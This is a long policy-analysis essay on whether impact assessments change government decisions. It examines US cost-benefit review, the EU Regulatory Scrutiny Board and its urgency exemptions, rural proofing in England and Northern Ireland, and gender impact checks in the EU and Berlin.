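Some rules pass a cost-benefit test however the agency calculates it. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 planning to scrap the rule that was phasing lead out of petrol. In a first analysis, the benefits exceeded the costs by so much that officials quickly organised a more detailed one. It estimated that a tighter limit would cost refiners less than $2 billion. The estimated benefits were more than $18 billion from lower blood pressure among adults, almost $2 billion from avoided medical treatment and remedial teaching for children, about $3 billion from savings on vehicle maintenance, and some $600 million from less pollution by cars running on the wrong fuel. The government then adopted a much tighter limit than the one it had planned to abolish.

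Even without the blood-pressure benefit, which was the largest, the other benefits come to more than $5 billion, well over twice the cost. The analysis also improved the rule by showing that letting refiners save up credits for early reductions would cut costs by another $200 million. Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw the review at the budget office, gave the credit to "a very fine piece of analysis". His testimony is stronger evidence than most of its kind because the administration had previously taken the opposite position. The change also went against the common suspicion that cost-benefit analysis only weakens regulation.

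In 1997 the economist Richard Morgenstern collected 12 accounts of environmental rules from economists who had worked on them. All the economists reported that analysis had improved the rule, with lower costs in all 12 cases and higher benefits in five. Hahn and Tetlock find the unanimity instructive, but it might also arise because the economists were judging their own work. Similarly, in some American environmental impact statements, agencies credited public comments for every change to a mitigation plan.

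The same economists acknowledged that analysis had helped to settle details, such as how strict a limit should be, but had seldom changed how officials framed the problem or led them to consider a different kind of solution. A co-author of the 2008 review saw the same thing while helping to draft the White House version of the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Early drafts would have required controls on toxic emissions that were infeasible or very expensive. Economic analysis helped to soften these requirements, but politics still mattered and the analysis made only a marginal difference. Even so, a small adjustment to a rule that costs billions may be worth more than the entire budget for analysing rules.

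### The search for a general effect

Cases like these show that analysis can change a decision, but not how often it does. Hahn and Tetlock reviewed the broader research and found no evidence of a significant general effect, even though both favour more cost-benefit analysis.

A study by Scott Farrow (2000) came closest to testing whether reviewers were rejecting rules that were poor value. It covered 69 rules that agencies proposed between 1967 and 1991. The rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the accepted ones, when they should have cost far more if reviewers were rejecting poor value. Final rules were no better value than proposed ones, and value for money did not improve over the period.

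Farrow's test could easily have missed a real effect. Its sample begins 14 years before Reagan's order. In a separate set of 79 rules, the cost of saving one life ranged from $100,000 for childproof lighters to more than $100 billion for a rule on solid waste. With variation that wide, a difference in a sample of 69 would have to be very large to be distinguishable from chance. The study also leaves out rules that officials never proposed because they expected the White House to reject them. Hahn and Tetlock suspect that this deterrence could be the duty's most important effect.

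By the agencies' own estimates, costs probably exceeded benefits for 14 of 95 major US rules from 1995 to 2005, by a combined $2.8 billion a year. So the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs does not block every rule whose costs exceed its benefits, but Congress had left agencies little choice over some rules. No one knows how many more rules would have had costs above their benefits without review.

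They argue that the duty is worth keeping because it is cheap. Analyzing a major rule cost about $700,000, plus about $20,000 in OIRA staff time, so around 100 such rules a year cost roughly $72 million. A single improvement on the scale of the petrol rule would pay for decades of this work, even if most of the analyses changed nothing. The estimate excludes the harm that delay causes to people a good rule would have protected.

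Poor analysis is one explanation for the weak effect. Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley graded 74 analyses of environmental rules against a checklist of 76 items and found that 69% had no figure for net benefits. The average analysis scored 30.0 up to 1990 and 30.5 afterwards, so the analyses had not become more complete as White House review continued.

The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a research institute that generally favours less regulation, ran a later scorecard. Its trained readers marked each analysis out of 20 on how well it covered the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs. For 126 rules that OIRA reviewed as proposals between 2008 and 2013, the average score was 10.67, with a range of 2 to 18. The institute's politics could affect the marks, for example by making readers harder to convince that a problem needs a federal rule. The risk is smaller because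 the criteria came from the budget office's own guidance and the readers scored the documents without knowing each other's marks. The politics matter more when people interpret a low score, which they can use to argue for fewer rules or for more economists.

The Mercatus readers also recorded whether the agency explained how it had used the analysis in its decision. Agencies did so for 53 of the 126 rules, or 42%. This is more direct evidence about box-ticking than any quality score, but it depends on what agencies chose to write. An agency may claim to have used an analysis that it ignored, or rely on one without saying so.

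### Analysis written for the defence

Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in 2009 that agencies write regulatory impact analyses to defend decisions they have already made. Carrigan and colleagues cite this charge and similar ones from other scholars and former officials, some of whom describe the analyses as documents for use in litigation. If the charge is right, many analyses are a formality, however good they look.

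Some details in the scorecards fit Wagner's account. In 11 of 60 environmental analyses, the agency had built a model to estimate the cost of its preferred option but did not use it for all the alternatives. An official still choosing between options would have wanted those estimates. When Congress relaxed the cost-benefit requirement for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the commission stopped doing the analysis because it expected to issue rules faster without it. Officials who relied on the analysis to choose between options would have had a reason to continue.

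Carrigan, Ellig and Xie tested whether impact analyses help to protect rules in court. Of the same 126 rules, 23 (18%) had added or changed a section that a court later struck down. The quality of the analysis made a detectable difference only where the agency had explained how it used the analysis. In those cases, each extra point on the Mercatus scale went with a 3.7-percentage-point fall in the probability of losing in court. An explanation raised the risk only for analyses that scored five or less.

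The researchers reason that a judge is more likely to examine an agency's analysis if the agency cites it. Interviews with 25 senior federal officials, 15 of them economists, are consistent with this. The officials mostly thought that a good analysis helps an agency win in court, particularly if the agency actually used it. They also thought that the quality of the analysis had little effect on whether anyone sued, which depended more on how costly and controversial the rule was.

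The statistical result is uncertain because the model includes more than 20 control variables but only 23 overturned rules, so a few unusual cases could account for it. A court may also strike down a section for reasons unrelated to economics. Jerry Ellig, one of the three researchers, had helped design the scorecard.

Even so, the study bears on Wagner's charge, because an agency that wrote its analysis for a judge would normally tell the judge what the analysis contributed, and most agencies did not. Many may have been writing only to get the rule past OIRA. Agencies also have a reason not to mention weak analyses, since the study suggests that an analysis they never mention does them no harm in court. The 42% figure may therefore understate how often officials used their analyses, and the threat of a lawsuit improves an analysis only if the agency intends to rely on it openly.

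### The Commission's assessments and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board

The European Commission, which normally has the sole right to propose EU laws, writes an impact assessment before it proposes one. Its guidelines require an assessment when the Commission has a choice of options and the proposal is likely to have significant economic, environmental or social effects or to involve significant spending. Officials in the responsible department define the problem, compare the options and consult the public. The same document covers effects on small businesses, fundamental rights, the climate and equality between women and men.

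The draft then goes to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board. According to the European Commission's page *What it does*, the Board has nine full-time members: a senior Commission official as chair, four other senior officials and four outside experts. Members serve a single three-year term and have no other policy duties. The Board gives the draft a positive opinion, a positive opinion with reservations, or a negative opinion.

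A negative opinion from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board stops the proposal until the department has revised the assessment and submitted it again. After a second negative opinion, only a designated vice-president of the Commission can put the proposal to all the commissioners, who may still adopt it. The Board judges only the analysis, whereas the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) also reviews the rule itself.

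*Better regulation in the European Union needs a fresh start* (2026), a brief from the Brussels economics think-tank Bruegel, reports that the European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has given negative opinions on about 40% of the assessments it received, a figure taken from a 2023 source. The Board's *RSB Annual Report 2023* records 50 assessments that year. The number fell to three in 2024, when the Commission's term was ending.

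A negative opinion almost guarantees that the impact assessment will change, because the department cannot otherwise proceed in the normal way, but it does not guarantee a change in the proposed law. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation* is a second opinion, positive with reservations, on a draft about what investment funds must tell their customers. The Board's *Impact assessment / Digital Networks Act* contains two opinions on the assessment for a telecoms law, one negative and one that let officials continue once they had revised the report. The latter asked them to remove repetition and analyse all four problems in a uniform way, which a department can do without changing the law it proposes. The number of negative opinions therefore does not measure how often reviews change decisions.

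The European Commission proposed the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2022 even though the Regulatory Scrutiny Board had rejected its impact assessment twice, partly for weak evidence that the law was necessary. The directive makes large companies check for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains. In 2021, the Board expressed reservations about a related proposal on company reporting, citing the burden on small firms, size thresholds that did not match those in other laws, and standards that went further than international ones.

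In February 2025 the Commission proposed amending both laws in a package known as Omnibus I. Bruegel notes that the reporting changes addressed problems the Board had raised in 2021. The Board probably deserves little credit for them, because the Commission acted four years after the warning and was responding to companies that wanted fewer obligations. The assessment appears to have given commissioners useful information that they acted on only when the politics had changed.

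Perfunctory use was common in the sample of EU and UK assessments that Dunlop and colleagues published in 2012, but about 40% of the assessments still improved understanding. The sample predates the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which began work in the mid-2010s, so it can't be used to judge whether the Board has helped.

The content of the assessments has probably improved. Andrea Renda examined the first 70, completed by June 2005, and found a best estimate of total costs in only 19%, compared with 65% of American environmental analyses. According to Bruegel, the Board now finds that about 40% of assessments fully estimate costs, and fewer fully estimate benefits. *Speed Over Substance* (Saravakos 2026), a paper for a network of free-market think-tanks, reports that about 61% of the assessments behind directives from 2022 to 2024 measured financial or administrative costs. The three studies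 used different standards, so they are only rough evidence of progress.

Once the Commission publishes a proposal, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, decide whether to pass it. The Council's *Handling of impact assessments within the Council* (2026) shows that governments substantively discussed the assessment for 23 of the 38 proposals that had one in 2025. Courts put little pressure on lawmakers to prepare or follow assessments. In November 2025 the EU's General Court, ruling against Amazon, repeated that lawmakers do not always need an impact assessment and are not bound by one. It added that over-optimistic assumptions in an assessment would not by themselves make a law disproportionate.

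### Exemptions and bypass

Both systems leave large areas uncovered. In the United States, the duty never applied to Congress. A 1990 law on aircraft noise forced airlines to replace planes early. Three economists later estimated that this cost about $10 billion and produced about $5 billion in benefits from quieter homes. They calculated that a different design could have produced a net benefit of $200 million. Independent regulators, such as those for finance and communications, were also exempt from OIRA's review for decades.

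Hahn and Tetlock recommended in 2008 that presidents extend the analysis to independent regulators, and the 2025 order that placed their rules under OIRA review was a step toward this. But another order from the same year gives the full cost-benefit analysis less influence over what agencies may do. It requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to keep the total cost of new rules, net of savings from repeals, below zero. This budget counts only costs. An agency proposing a rule like the one on leaded petrol would have to find offsetting savings even though the benefits were many times the cost, and repealing a beneficial rule would count as a gain.

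In the EU, the usual way to bypass an impact assessment is an exemption for urgency. In 2025, the Commission made 116 proposals under the procedure by which the Parliament and the Council jointly pass most laws. It provided impact assessments for 38 of them, or 33%, compared with 67% in 2017 and 15% in 2024. Judging by the Council's figures, there were only about 20 separate assessments, since one assessment can cover several proposals and a single document accompanied 10 of the 38. For another 43 proposals, officials published a staff paper instead, up to three months after the proposal. The other 35 had neither, although a few staff papers were still due.

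Minor and technical proposals need no assessment, so these figures do not measure rule-breaking. In explaining the 35, the Commission cited a proposal's limited or technical nature eight times and urgency eight times. The Commission has agreed that proposals listed in its annual work programme will generally have an assessment, so they are a fairer test. It provided one for 23 of the 48 such proposals. It also issued 741 pieces of secondary legislation, which fill in the details of existing laws, with no assessments. Most were routine, such as product authorisations, but Bruegel points out that some involve costs and political choices.

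The missing assessments included those for the ten simplification packages of 2025, which contained some of the year's most contested proposals. Several governments told the Council they could accept the exemption for pure simplification, but that the packages also introduced new policy whose effects nobody had properly assessed.

The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s compliance with its ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2026) covers three complaints from civil society groups about Omnibus I, two 2023 proposals on migrant smuggling, and a 2024 change to farm policy. In each case the Commission had skipped the impact assessment and public consultation because it considered the matter urgent.

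In November 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found that the procedural failings together amounted to maladministration. The Commission's rules did not define urgency, and the reasons it gave for acting urgently ranged from farmers' protests to its leaders' changing priorities. Anjinho observed that so broad a reading let the leadership declare anything urgent. The Commission had also given its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on Omnibus I, although its fast-track procedure allows 48 hours. That left officials little chance to spot a mistake, which is one of the ways an assessment might have changed the proposal.

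The Commission replied that it had objective reasons to hurry, and promised better records and explanations. In April 2026 it announced wider changes, set out in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (European Commission, 2026). Major proposals will still need an assessment and a graded opinion from the Board. For "targeted" proposals, which do not significantly alter the aims of an existing law, the Board will only make recommendations. Urgent proposals with significant effects will get an assessment "where feasible", and the Board will make recommendations on those too. In exceptional cases the commissioner responsible for better regulation can waive these steps, and officials must then publish a staff paper within three months. The listed grounds for urgency include a "political context creating a need for urgent action".

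Alberto Alemanno, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Deregulating Better Regulation* (2026) that this makes the shortcuts of 2025 permanent. He objects that the Commission decides whether a proposal is targeted or urgent and the Board has no say. Saravakos, who wants simpler EU law and accepts the reform's aim, also fears that faster procedures will weaken the assessments. The Commission expects the opposite, saying that shorter, more focused assessments will let it produce more of them and that the Board will examine proposals it does not see now.

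The reform is looser than the previous written rules, because fewer proposals will face an opinion that can delay them. It could still be stricter than the Commission's practice in 2025 if many of the proposals that had only a staff paper now go to the Board. The number of waivers will be the best early evidence of which comparison matters more.

The Commission has promised to record every waiver and explain it in the proposal. The Ombudsman closed her cases in June 2026 unconvinced that the changes would work, and said she would monitor how the Commission applied the revised rules. She noted that the promised records seemed to cover requests from individual departments, but in the three cases she examined, the requests had come from the Commission's political leaders and its deputy secretary-general.

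## Rural proofing in England and Northern Ireland

No official reviewer in England or Northern Ireland can send a rural assessment back to the department that wrote it, though reviewers in Washington and Brussels can do this with economic analyses. England has relied on a policy commitment since 2000. Northern Ireland made a similar commitment in 2002 and turned it into law in 2016, so its experience is a rough test of whether a statute makes officials take an assessment more seriously.

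### The English commitment

Tony Blair's government had a reputation for ignoring the countryside when it published its Rural White Paper in 2000. Ministers promised that officials would consider whether a policy might affect rural areas differently, assess any difference likely to be significant, and adjust the policy where necessary (Atterton 2008, *Rural Proofing in England*). The Countryside Agency, a public body, monitored the work and gave officials a checklist. One question was whether a service would cost more to provide where people live far apart. If so, the Agency suggested adding a "sparsity" factor to the funding formula to give thinly populated areas more money per head.

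Defra's guidance of 2022 has four questions, which the Scottish Government lists in its review of rural proofing in nine countries:

1. What direct or indirect effects will the policy have on rural areas?
2. How large are those effects?
3. How can officials adapt the policy to work best in rural areas?
4. What effect has the policy had there, and how can officials adapt it further?

Suppose a department plans to pay nurseries a flat rate for each child. A town nursery with 40 children can cover its staff costs at that rate, but a village nursery with eight cannot, so it closes. Officials who ask the first two questions should discover this before they set the rate. They could then pay small nurseries more, or let a childminder use the village hall. The fourth question arises only after payments begin, when the officials who designed the grant may have moved to other jobs.

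### What the English reviews found

In its first annual report, for 2001–02, the Countryside Agency found that every department had appointed a contact for rural issues, but fewer than half had built rural proofing into their policymaking procedures. Later reports described growing awareness, a few successes and disappointing results. The Commission for Rural Communities, which took over the monitoring, found in 2007 that rural proofing still depended largely on the judgment of individual officials. Atterton reviewed all the reports and concluded that their main message had barely changed. She adds that poor monitoring may explain part of the lack of evidence, because departments did not always report what they had done.

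The clearest example of a changed policy is a broadband grant from the Department of Trade and Industry, which included a sparsity weighting. The Rural Advocate, whose job was to speak up for rural England within government, cited two national strategies from 2008, *Enterprise: Unlocking the UK's Talent* and *Innovation Nation*, as evidence that rural proofing needed to improve.

The broadband grant is weaker evidence than it looks, because officials would probably have noticed without a checklist that cables to scattered houses cost more. A checklist had more to contribute to the enterprise strategy, which officials could write without thinking about villages, but it apparently failed there. The Commission's 2007 report described the same pattern across government, with departments more likely to rural proof a policy that already had a geographical element. It also found that lobbying by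 outside groups was an effective way to get a policy proofed, so some of the successes may be partly due to lobbying.

Rural proofing worked best when it started early or had senior support. Atterton's example is the Treasury's spending reviews of 2002 and 2004, which set departments' budgets. The Treasury told departments to rural proof their budget assessments, and officials have more reason to do that for the ministry that controls their budget than for a monitoring body that can only publish a report.

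The monitoring bodies did not last long either. The government wound down a cabinet committee on rural affairs, replaced the Countryside Agency with the much smaller Commission, and abolished the Commission in 2013. Lord Cameron of Dillington, a former chair of the Countryside Agency, reviewed rural proofing for ministers in 2015 and again found that practice varied between departments. According to Defra's account of the policy, a House of Lords committee under Lord Foster of Bath called in 2019 for better rural services and a rural strategy for England. The government reaffirmed its commitment to rural proofing all policies, and Defra published progress reports in 2021 and 2022.

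The Rural Coalition, an alliance of countryside organisations, responded to the 2021 report by crediting Defra with better data, support for research and more contact with rural groups. But it found it hard to look at national policies and "point to anything about their design or implementation that adjusts for rural needs". The foreword to the 2022 report, Defra's *Delivering for rural England*, mentions new farming schemes and grants for farmers. These show that the government spends money in the countryside, but not that rural proofing changed a decision. Evidence of that would be a national policy on schools or buses, say, that officials altered after assessing its rural effects.

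In April 2025 Defra set up a Rural Taskforce of about a dozen organisations representing rural businesses, communities, public services and universities. Its work led to Defra's *Future of Rural England Report* (July 2026), in which ministers promised that departments would consider rural effects from the start of a policy or investment decision. According to FarmingUK's *Rural England contributes £259bn but is still held back, Defra warns* (2026), critics had accused previous governments of "end of pipe" proofing, or checking a policy only after settling it. The Countryside Agency was already making that complaint in the early 2000s.

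Ministers also promised a cross-government Rural Proofing Board. The Rural Services Network, a body for rural councils and other service providers, welcomed it in *RSN Response To DEFRA's Future Of Rural England Report* (2026). Keir Starmer's government had left office by the time Angela Eagle, the environment secretary, outlined plans for the board on 19 November. ShootingUK's *Defra denies rural affairs claim, new board* (2026) reports that within days Defra denied that its restructuring would drop rural affairs.

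The Scottish Government describes an earlier Rural Affairs Board in England that met regularly to oversee rural proofing, but the complaints continued. The new board would improve on it if it could delay a proposal, or if it published a list of the policies it had asked departments to change.

### Northern Ireland's move to a statute

Northern Ireland's departments also began by promising to rural proof their policies. A study commissioned by the agriculture department in 2005 concluded that rural proofing had not effectively influenced decisions. Officials simplified and relaunched the process, with training and new guidance in 2011. Complaints continued that departments carried it out poorly and disclosed too little, so the agriculture minister proposed a law in 2015.

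The Rural Needs Act received Royal Assent in May 2016. DAERA's *Rural Needs Act (Northern Ireland) 2016 Explanatory Notes* (2016) list its aims, including effective implementation and a public record of what authorities do. The Act took effect for departments and councils in June 2017 and for other listed bodies, such as health trusts and the police, a year later. It covers policies, strategies, plans and public services.

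DAERA recommends a Rural Needs Impact Assessment for each of these activities, although the Act does not prescribe one. The Scottish Government sets out the template's six steps:

1. **Define the issue.** Officials state the objectives, what "rural" means in this case and what a fair rural outcome would be.
2. **Understand the situation.** They collect statistics, research and the views of rural people.
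3. **Develop and appraise options.** They look for barriers and extra costs in rural areas, and for ways around them.
4. **Prepare for delivery.** They check that rural areas have the means to deliver the policy and that local bodies can adapt it.
5. **Implement and monitor.** They choose rural indicators or targets.
6. **Evaluate and review.** They decide how to measure the results and use the lessons later.

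The official who carried out the assessment and an approver both sign the form. In the fifth and sixth steps, officials are asked to plan how to check the results, but no outside body makes sure that anyone carries out the plans.

DAERA's *Report on the Review of the Implementation of the Rural Needs Act* (2020) presents a working group's review of the Act's first two years. Most of the group's members came from authorities subject to the duty, and the others included academics and representatives of rural organisations. The group received completed questionnaires from 16 authorities, about 42% of those it asked, and from 47 rural organisations. It also read 11 assessments that authorities had published online.

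In some cases, officials had filled in the form after completing the activity and had done no assessment. This is box-ticking even under a narrow definition, because a form completed after the decision cannot inform it. One official had reportedly asked how quickly the form could be filled in, and another whether they needed to read the guidance. Very few of the rural organisations had dealt directly with an authority about an assessment.

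On the other hand, most of the properly completed forms in the sample indicated that rural needs had influenced the activity, which the group took as a sign that the Act was working. But a majority of a subset of 11 is only a handful of forms, and counting only properly completed forms leaves out the worst ones. The sample also contained only published assessments, most of them attached to public consultations, and officials probably take more care with documents that people will read.

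Some authorities complained of "rural needs fatigue" from completing forms about internal or technical matters that could not affect rural people. The group recommended a shorter form for such cases. In a later answer to a written question from Assembly member Patsy McGlone, the minister said that DAERA had fully implemented 16 of the 18 recommendations the group addressed to it (McGlone, *AQW 16150/22-27*, 2024). The minister also wanted a wider review of the Act. The 2020 exercise had deliberately left out the Act's effect on policies and services.

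### What the growth in assessments shows

Authorities reported 157 assessments in the Act's first reporting period and 666 in the year to March 2025. Andrew Muir, DAERA's minister, gave both figures to the Assembly and saw them as "continued progress in embedding rural considerations across government decision-making" (Muir (2026), in *Rural Needs Annual Monitoring Report*).

Part of the growth has simpler causes. The Act at first applied only to departments and councils, while the latest figure includes 16 other bodies. Northern Ireland also had no functioning Assembly or Executive from 2017 until early 2020, and the working group expected departments to report more activities once those institutions returned. These causes do not explain all of the growth. The Department of Education and its associated bodies completed 17 assessments in 2020–21 and 79 in 2024–25, according to McGlone's *AQW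 37758/22-27* (2026), and the law had applied to them for years by then. Officials may have become more conscientious about rural needs, or only about completing the form. DAERA expects to add many more authorities to the list, so the total will probably rise again whether or not the assessments improve.

The first 16 entries in DAERA's *Rural Needs Annual Monitoring Report* for 2024–25 come from DAERA itself, the department with the most expertise in rural needs. They include the addition of XL bully dogs to the list of dangerous dogs, an increase in marine licence fees in line with inflation, and technical amendments to regulations on hops. In each case the department found little or no particular effect on rural people. Another entry assesses the rural needs of a grant scheme that exists only for rural community groups. None of the 16 records a change that the department made because of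 the assessment.

The entries are short, so a summary could omit a change that was made. Authorities answer only one question, how they had due regard to rural needs, and they can answer it truthfully by describing what they considered without saying whether it made any difference.

### Counting "enhanced" services

In January 2026 McGlone asked ministers how many assessments their departments had done over five years, and which strategies and services had been "enhanced as a consequence". Several could not answer the second part. The finance and economy departments, which had done 62 and 126 assessments, replied that the Act does not require anyone to record enhancements (McGlone, *AQW 37861/22-27*, 2026; McGlone, *AQW 37862/22-27*, 2026). DAERA had done 158, and its minister replied that the Act gives the department no power to evaluate the information in assessments (McGlone, *AQW 37663/22-27*,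 2026).

This is a narrow reading of the law. The Act lets DAERA carry out or commission research into any matter relating to rural needs, and its working group read and judged 11 assessments in 2019. The department has no duty to evaluate the assessments, but it could choose 50 of the 666 activities at random, compare the drafts with the final versions and ask the officials what changed.

The health minister did provide figures, which McGlone also published. The table adds up the five years from 2020–21 to 2024–25.

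| Body | Assessments | Strategies or services "enhanced" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Health | 123 | 11 | 9% |
| Northern Trust | 57 | 37 | 65% |
| Western Trust | 51 | could not say | |
| Southern Trust | 22 | could not say | |
| South Eastern Trust | 21 | could not say | |
| Fire and Rescue Service | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Public Health Agency | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Belfast Trust | 15 | 5 | 33% |
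| Total | 329 | 66 reported | 20% to 49% |

The three trusts that could not say how many of their assessments led to an enhancement would have had to reread each one, and told the minister that they lacked the staff time. They account for 94 of the 329 assessments. The overall rate is therefore between 20% (66 of 329), if none of the 94 led to an enhancement, and 49% (160 of 329), if all of them did. For the five bodies that answered, the rate is 28% (66 of 235).

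Even the 28% is not a reliable average, because the bodies evidently counted enhancements differently. The Northern Trust and the Public Health Agency did 76 of the 235 assessments and reported 50 of the 66 enhancements. The fire service reported none in five years. Trusts run local clinics and may have more chances to adapt a service than a department writing a regional strategy, but that would hardly explain a gap of 65% to 9%.

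The names of the enhanced services raise more doubts. The Northern Trust's list includes the temporary closure of Ardrath House in Magherafelt. The assessment may have led to a gentler closure, with transport for the people affected, but the list gives no such detail. The trust also counted a rehabilitation unit at Whiteabbey in two successive years, and it counted four vocational training services from different providers as separate enhancements. Both the Northern and Belfast trusts listed the introduction of the same electronic health record system.

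Gordon Lyons, the communities minister, gave the Assembly a similar reply (Lyons (2026), in *AQW 37759/22-27*). His department listed 24 enhancements from 247 assessments, or 10%, which is close to the Department of Health's 9%. The Housing Executive listed no enhancements from 132 assessments. Sport NI counted all 44 of its assessments as enhancements, although it explained that location, rural or urban, was not a factor for many of the programmes. The Arts Council listed one enhancement and no assessments.

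An "enhanced" service can be one that an assessment changed, one that officials think is good for rural people, or one that they assessed. The answers are self-reports, which ministers gave to a politician who represents a largely rural constituency and wanted to know what the law had achieved. The officials who wrote the assessments probably supplied many of the answers, and nobody asked them whether they would have made the changes anyway.

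Researchers can still use the lists to decide where to look. In 2024–25 the Northern Trust listed a redesigned cancer service with a mobile treatment unit, the sort of remedy that rural proofing guidance recommends. If the trust added the unit after finding that patients had long journeys, the decision changed, but if doctors had wanted the unit from the beginning, the assessment only described it. The trust's planning papers could show which happened. Researchers could check the Department of Health's claim about its review of general surgery in the same way, by comparing drafts of the surgical standards from before and after the assessment.

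A zero is equally hard to interpret. The fire service may have studied rural needs carefully 21 times and found its plans adequate, in which case the assessments gave it useful information, or it may have just filled in the forms without much study. The 9% and 10% from the two departments are probably closer to the true rate than the higher figures, because those departments were willing to report that most of their assessments had enhanced nothing. Even so, these two figures may include changes that would have happened anyway, and they leave out changes made in anticipation of an assessment.

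On this evidence, the statute has made rural assessment more common and more visible. A resident of Northern Ireland can look up what each authority assessed in a given year, while English departments can put the analysis in a business case that nobody outside sees. McGlone could ask his questions partly because the law had produced something to count. But there is no comparable figure for how often assessments changed decisions before 2017, or in England at any time, so nobody can show that the statute has made such changes more frequent. England is also a poor comparison because about 17% of its population is rural, compared with 36% in Northern Ireland, where ministers have stronger political reasons to consider rural areas regardless of the law.

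### Whether "rural" is the right unit of need

Some researchers doubt that officials should be proofing for rural areas at all. Erin Sherry and Sally Shortall have made this argument about Northern Ireland, and Shortall and Margaret Alston have questioned the case for rural proofing in a comparison with Australia. They object that rural proofing treats living in a rural area as a need in itself, although many people in the countryside are prosperous and an average for rural areas cannot identify those who are not. Atterton also asks whether adjusting policies to benefit rural areas is fair to towns.

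Suppose a health trust serves 1,000 rural households, 100 of them without a car, and 4,000 urban households, 1,200 of them without a car. The trust moves a clinic to an out-of-town site and sets aside £100,000 to help rural patients. If it divides the money equally among rural households, £90,000 goes to households with cars, and the 1,200 urban households without cars get nothing. If the trust had assessed who would struggle to reach the new site, it would have found 1,300 households, most of them in town.

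Defenders of rural proofing reply that it is more about the cost and practicality of providing a service than about poverty. English policy papers refer to a "rural premium", the extra cost of serving people who live far apart, whether or not they are well off. In the example, an urban household without a car can probably take a bus to the clinic, while a rural one may have no bus. Helping a rural household could therefore be more urgent and more expensive than helping an urban one, which the count of households does not show. English guidance also tells officials to use small-area data and to expect rural places to differ, so a careful assessment need not rely on a rural average.

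The reply is convincing for services that depend on distance, such as clinics, buses and broadband, but much less so for the many activities in the Northern Irish returns where officials found no difference between town and country. A duty that applied only when a proposal moved a service, closed a site or relied on travel or an internet connection would still cover the clinic and the nursery, without requiring officials to assess the rural needs of hop growers and dog owners.

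## Gender mainstreaming in the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom

Gender mainstreaming could cover more policies than rural proofing, because almost any decision about tax, work, health or transport could affect women and men differently. At a United Nations conference in Beijing in 1995, governments agreed to seek an analysis of a policy's effects on women and men before deciding on it. This analysis is usually called a gender impact assessment. Canada, which made its own commitment the same year, calls it gender-based analysis.

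### A worked gender impact assessment

Suppose a finance ministry plans to raise the amount people can earn tax-free from £12,000 to £13,000 a year. At a tax rate of 20%, the change saves £200 a year for anyone who earns more than £13,000, but nothing for anyone who earns less than £12,000, because they already pay no income tax.

The proposed tax cut does not mention women or men, so officials need data by sex to see whether it treats them alike. In an invented group of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 300 women and 150 men earn less than £12,000, and everyone else earns more than £13,000. The tax cut costs £310,000, and 55% of it goes to men. Officials look for an alternative that costs the same and find that the ministry could pay everyone £155.

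| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Earn too little to gain from the tax cut | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Value of the tax cut | £140,000 | £170,000 | £310,000 |
| Value of a £155 payment to everyone | £155,000 | £155,000 | £310,000 |

The minister can revise the plan and make the payment, or knowingly keep the less equal tax cut because the government promised it.

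The payment also reaches the 150 low-paid men, and an analysis by income would have found the same gap. The analysis by sex is more useful when officials ask why twice as many women as men earn so little. If many of the women work short hours because they look after children, cheaper childcare might help them more than £155 a year.

### Gender in EU budgets and impact assessments

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, examined whether the Commission had applied gender mainstreaming to the budget from 2014 onwards, as the treaties require. Its report, *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021), found no effective framework for doing so. Only 4 of the 58 spending programmes for 2014 to 2020 had an explicit objective related to gender, and only 5 had a related indicator. The Commission had also made little use of data broken down by sex, which officials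 need to get past the first step of the tax example.

These counts cover what programmes set out to do, so they do not measure how much women gained from the money. A programme can benefit women without a stated objective to do so, but without an objective or an indicator, officials have little reason to check whether it did. The auditors also found that programmes took more account of gender where the law set detailed requirements, which suggests that a general treaty duty is too vague to guide officials by itself.

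The Commission's general impact assessments give officials another chance to consider gender. Smismans and Minto chose 35 assessments from 2011 to 2014, five from each of seven departments, searched them for words such as "women" and "equality", and read the paragraphs they found. They left out one assessment, on the number of women on company boards, because gender was its main subject. Only 10 of the other 34 dealt with gender. Gender accounted for 39 of the 1,444 paragraphs about the six treaty objectives they studied, or 3%, and 11 of the 39 were in one assessment for the Erasmus education programme.

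All 10 came from the departments for education, employment and justice. The departments for competition, the environment, the internal market, and health and consumers produced 20 assessments without a paragraph on gender. One was for a law on baby food. Another was about controlling a beetle that attacks maize, where officials could reasonably have decided that gender was irrelevant. None of the 20 assessments included a reason for leaving gender out.

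Commission officials were more careful about the environment than about gender, and in eight assessments they explained why there was no significant environmental effect to analyse. Smismans and Minto attribute this to the Commission's guidelines, which made the environment one of three main headings but listed gender as a topic under social effects. They recommend that officials should have to give a reason whenever they consider one of the treaty objectives irrelevant. Their sample is more than a decade old, and counting paragraphs does not measure the quality of the analysis.

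### Berlin's compulsory check

Berlin, which is both a city and a German federal state, has required its officials to address gender in this way since 2005. Its government, the Senate, must assess how its bills would affect women and men, using a form called the Gender Check. The department drafting a bill first does a relevance check to decide whether the bill is likely to affect women and men differently. If so, it completes a main check, giving evidence and describing the expected differences, the bill's contribution to equality and the implications for spending.

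Martinaitis (2026), in *Participation of Berlin in the Gender Flagship Project*, describes an evaluation based on more than 500 Senate bills from 2015 and 2022 and interviews with officials. About 90% of the bills included the gender impact check, but many gave only a vague justification, often asserting no gender impact without data or reasoning. Officials frequently completed the check in the final stages of drafting, after settling most of the bill. The offices that handle submissions make sure the section is complete, but nobody evaluates its quality.

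Berlin's 90% is much higher than the 29% of Commission assessments that dealt with gender. The comparison is rough, because the Berlin figure counts completed forms and the Commission figure counts relevant paragraphs in long documents. Still, a compulsory section evidently makes officials write something. When they write "no gender impact" at the end without evidence, the check is box-ticking. Some of these statements must be correct, but a reader cannot tell which.

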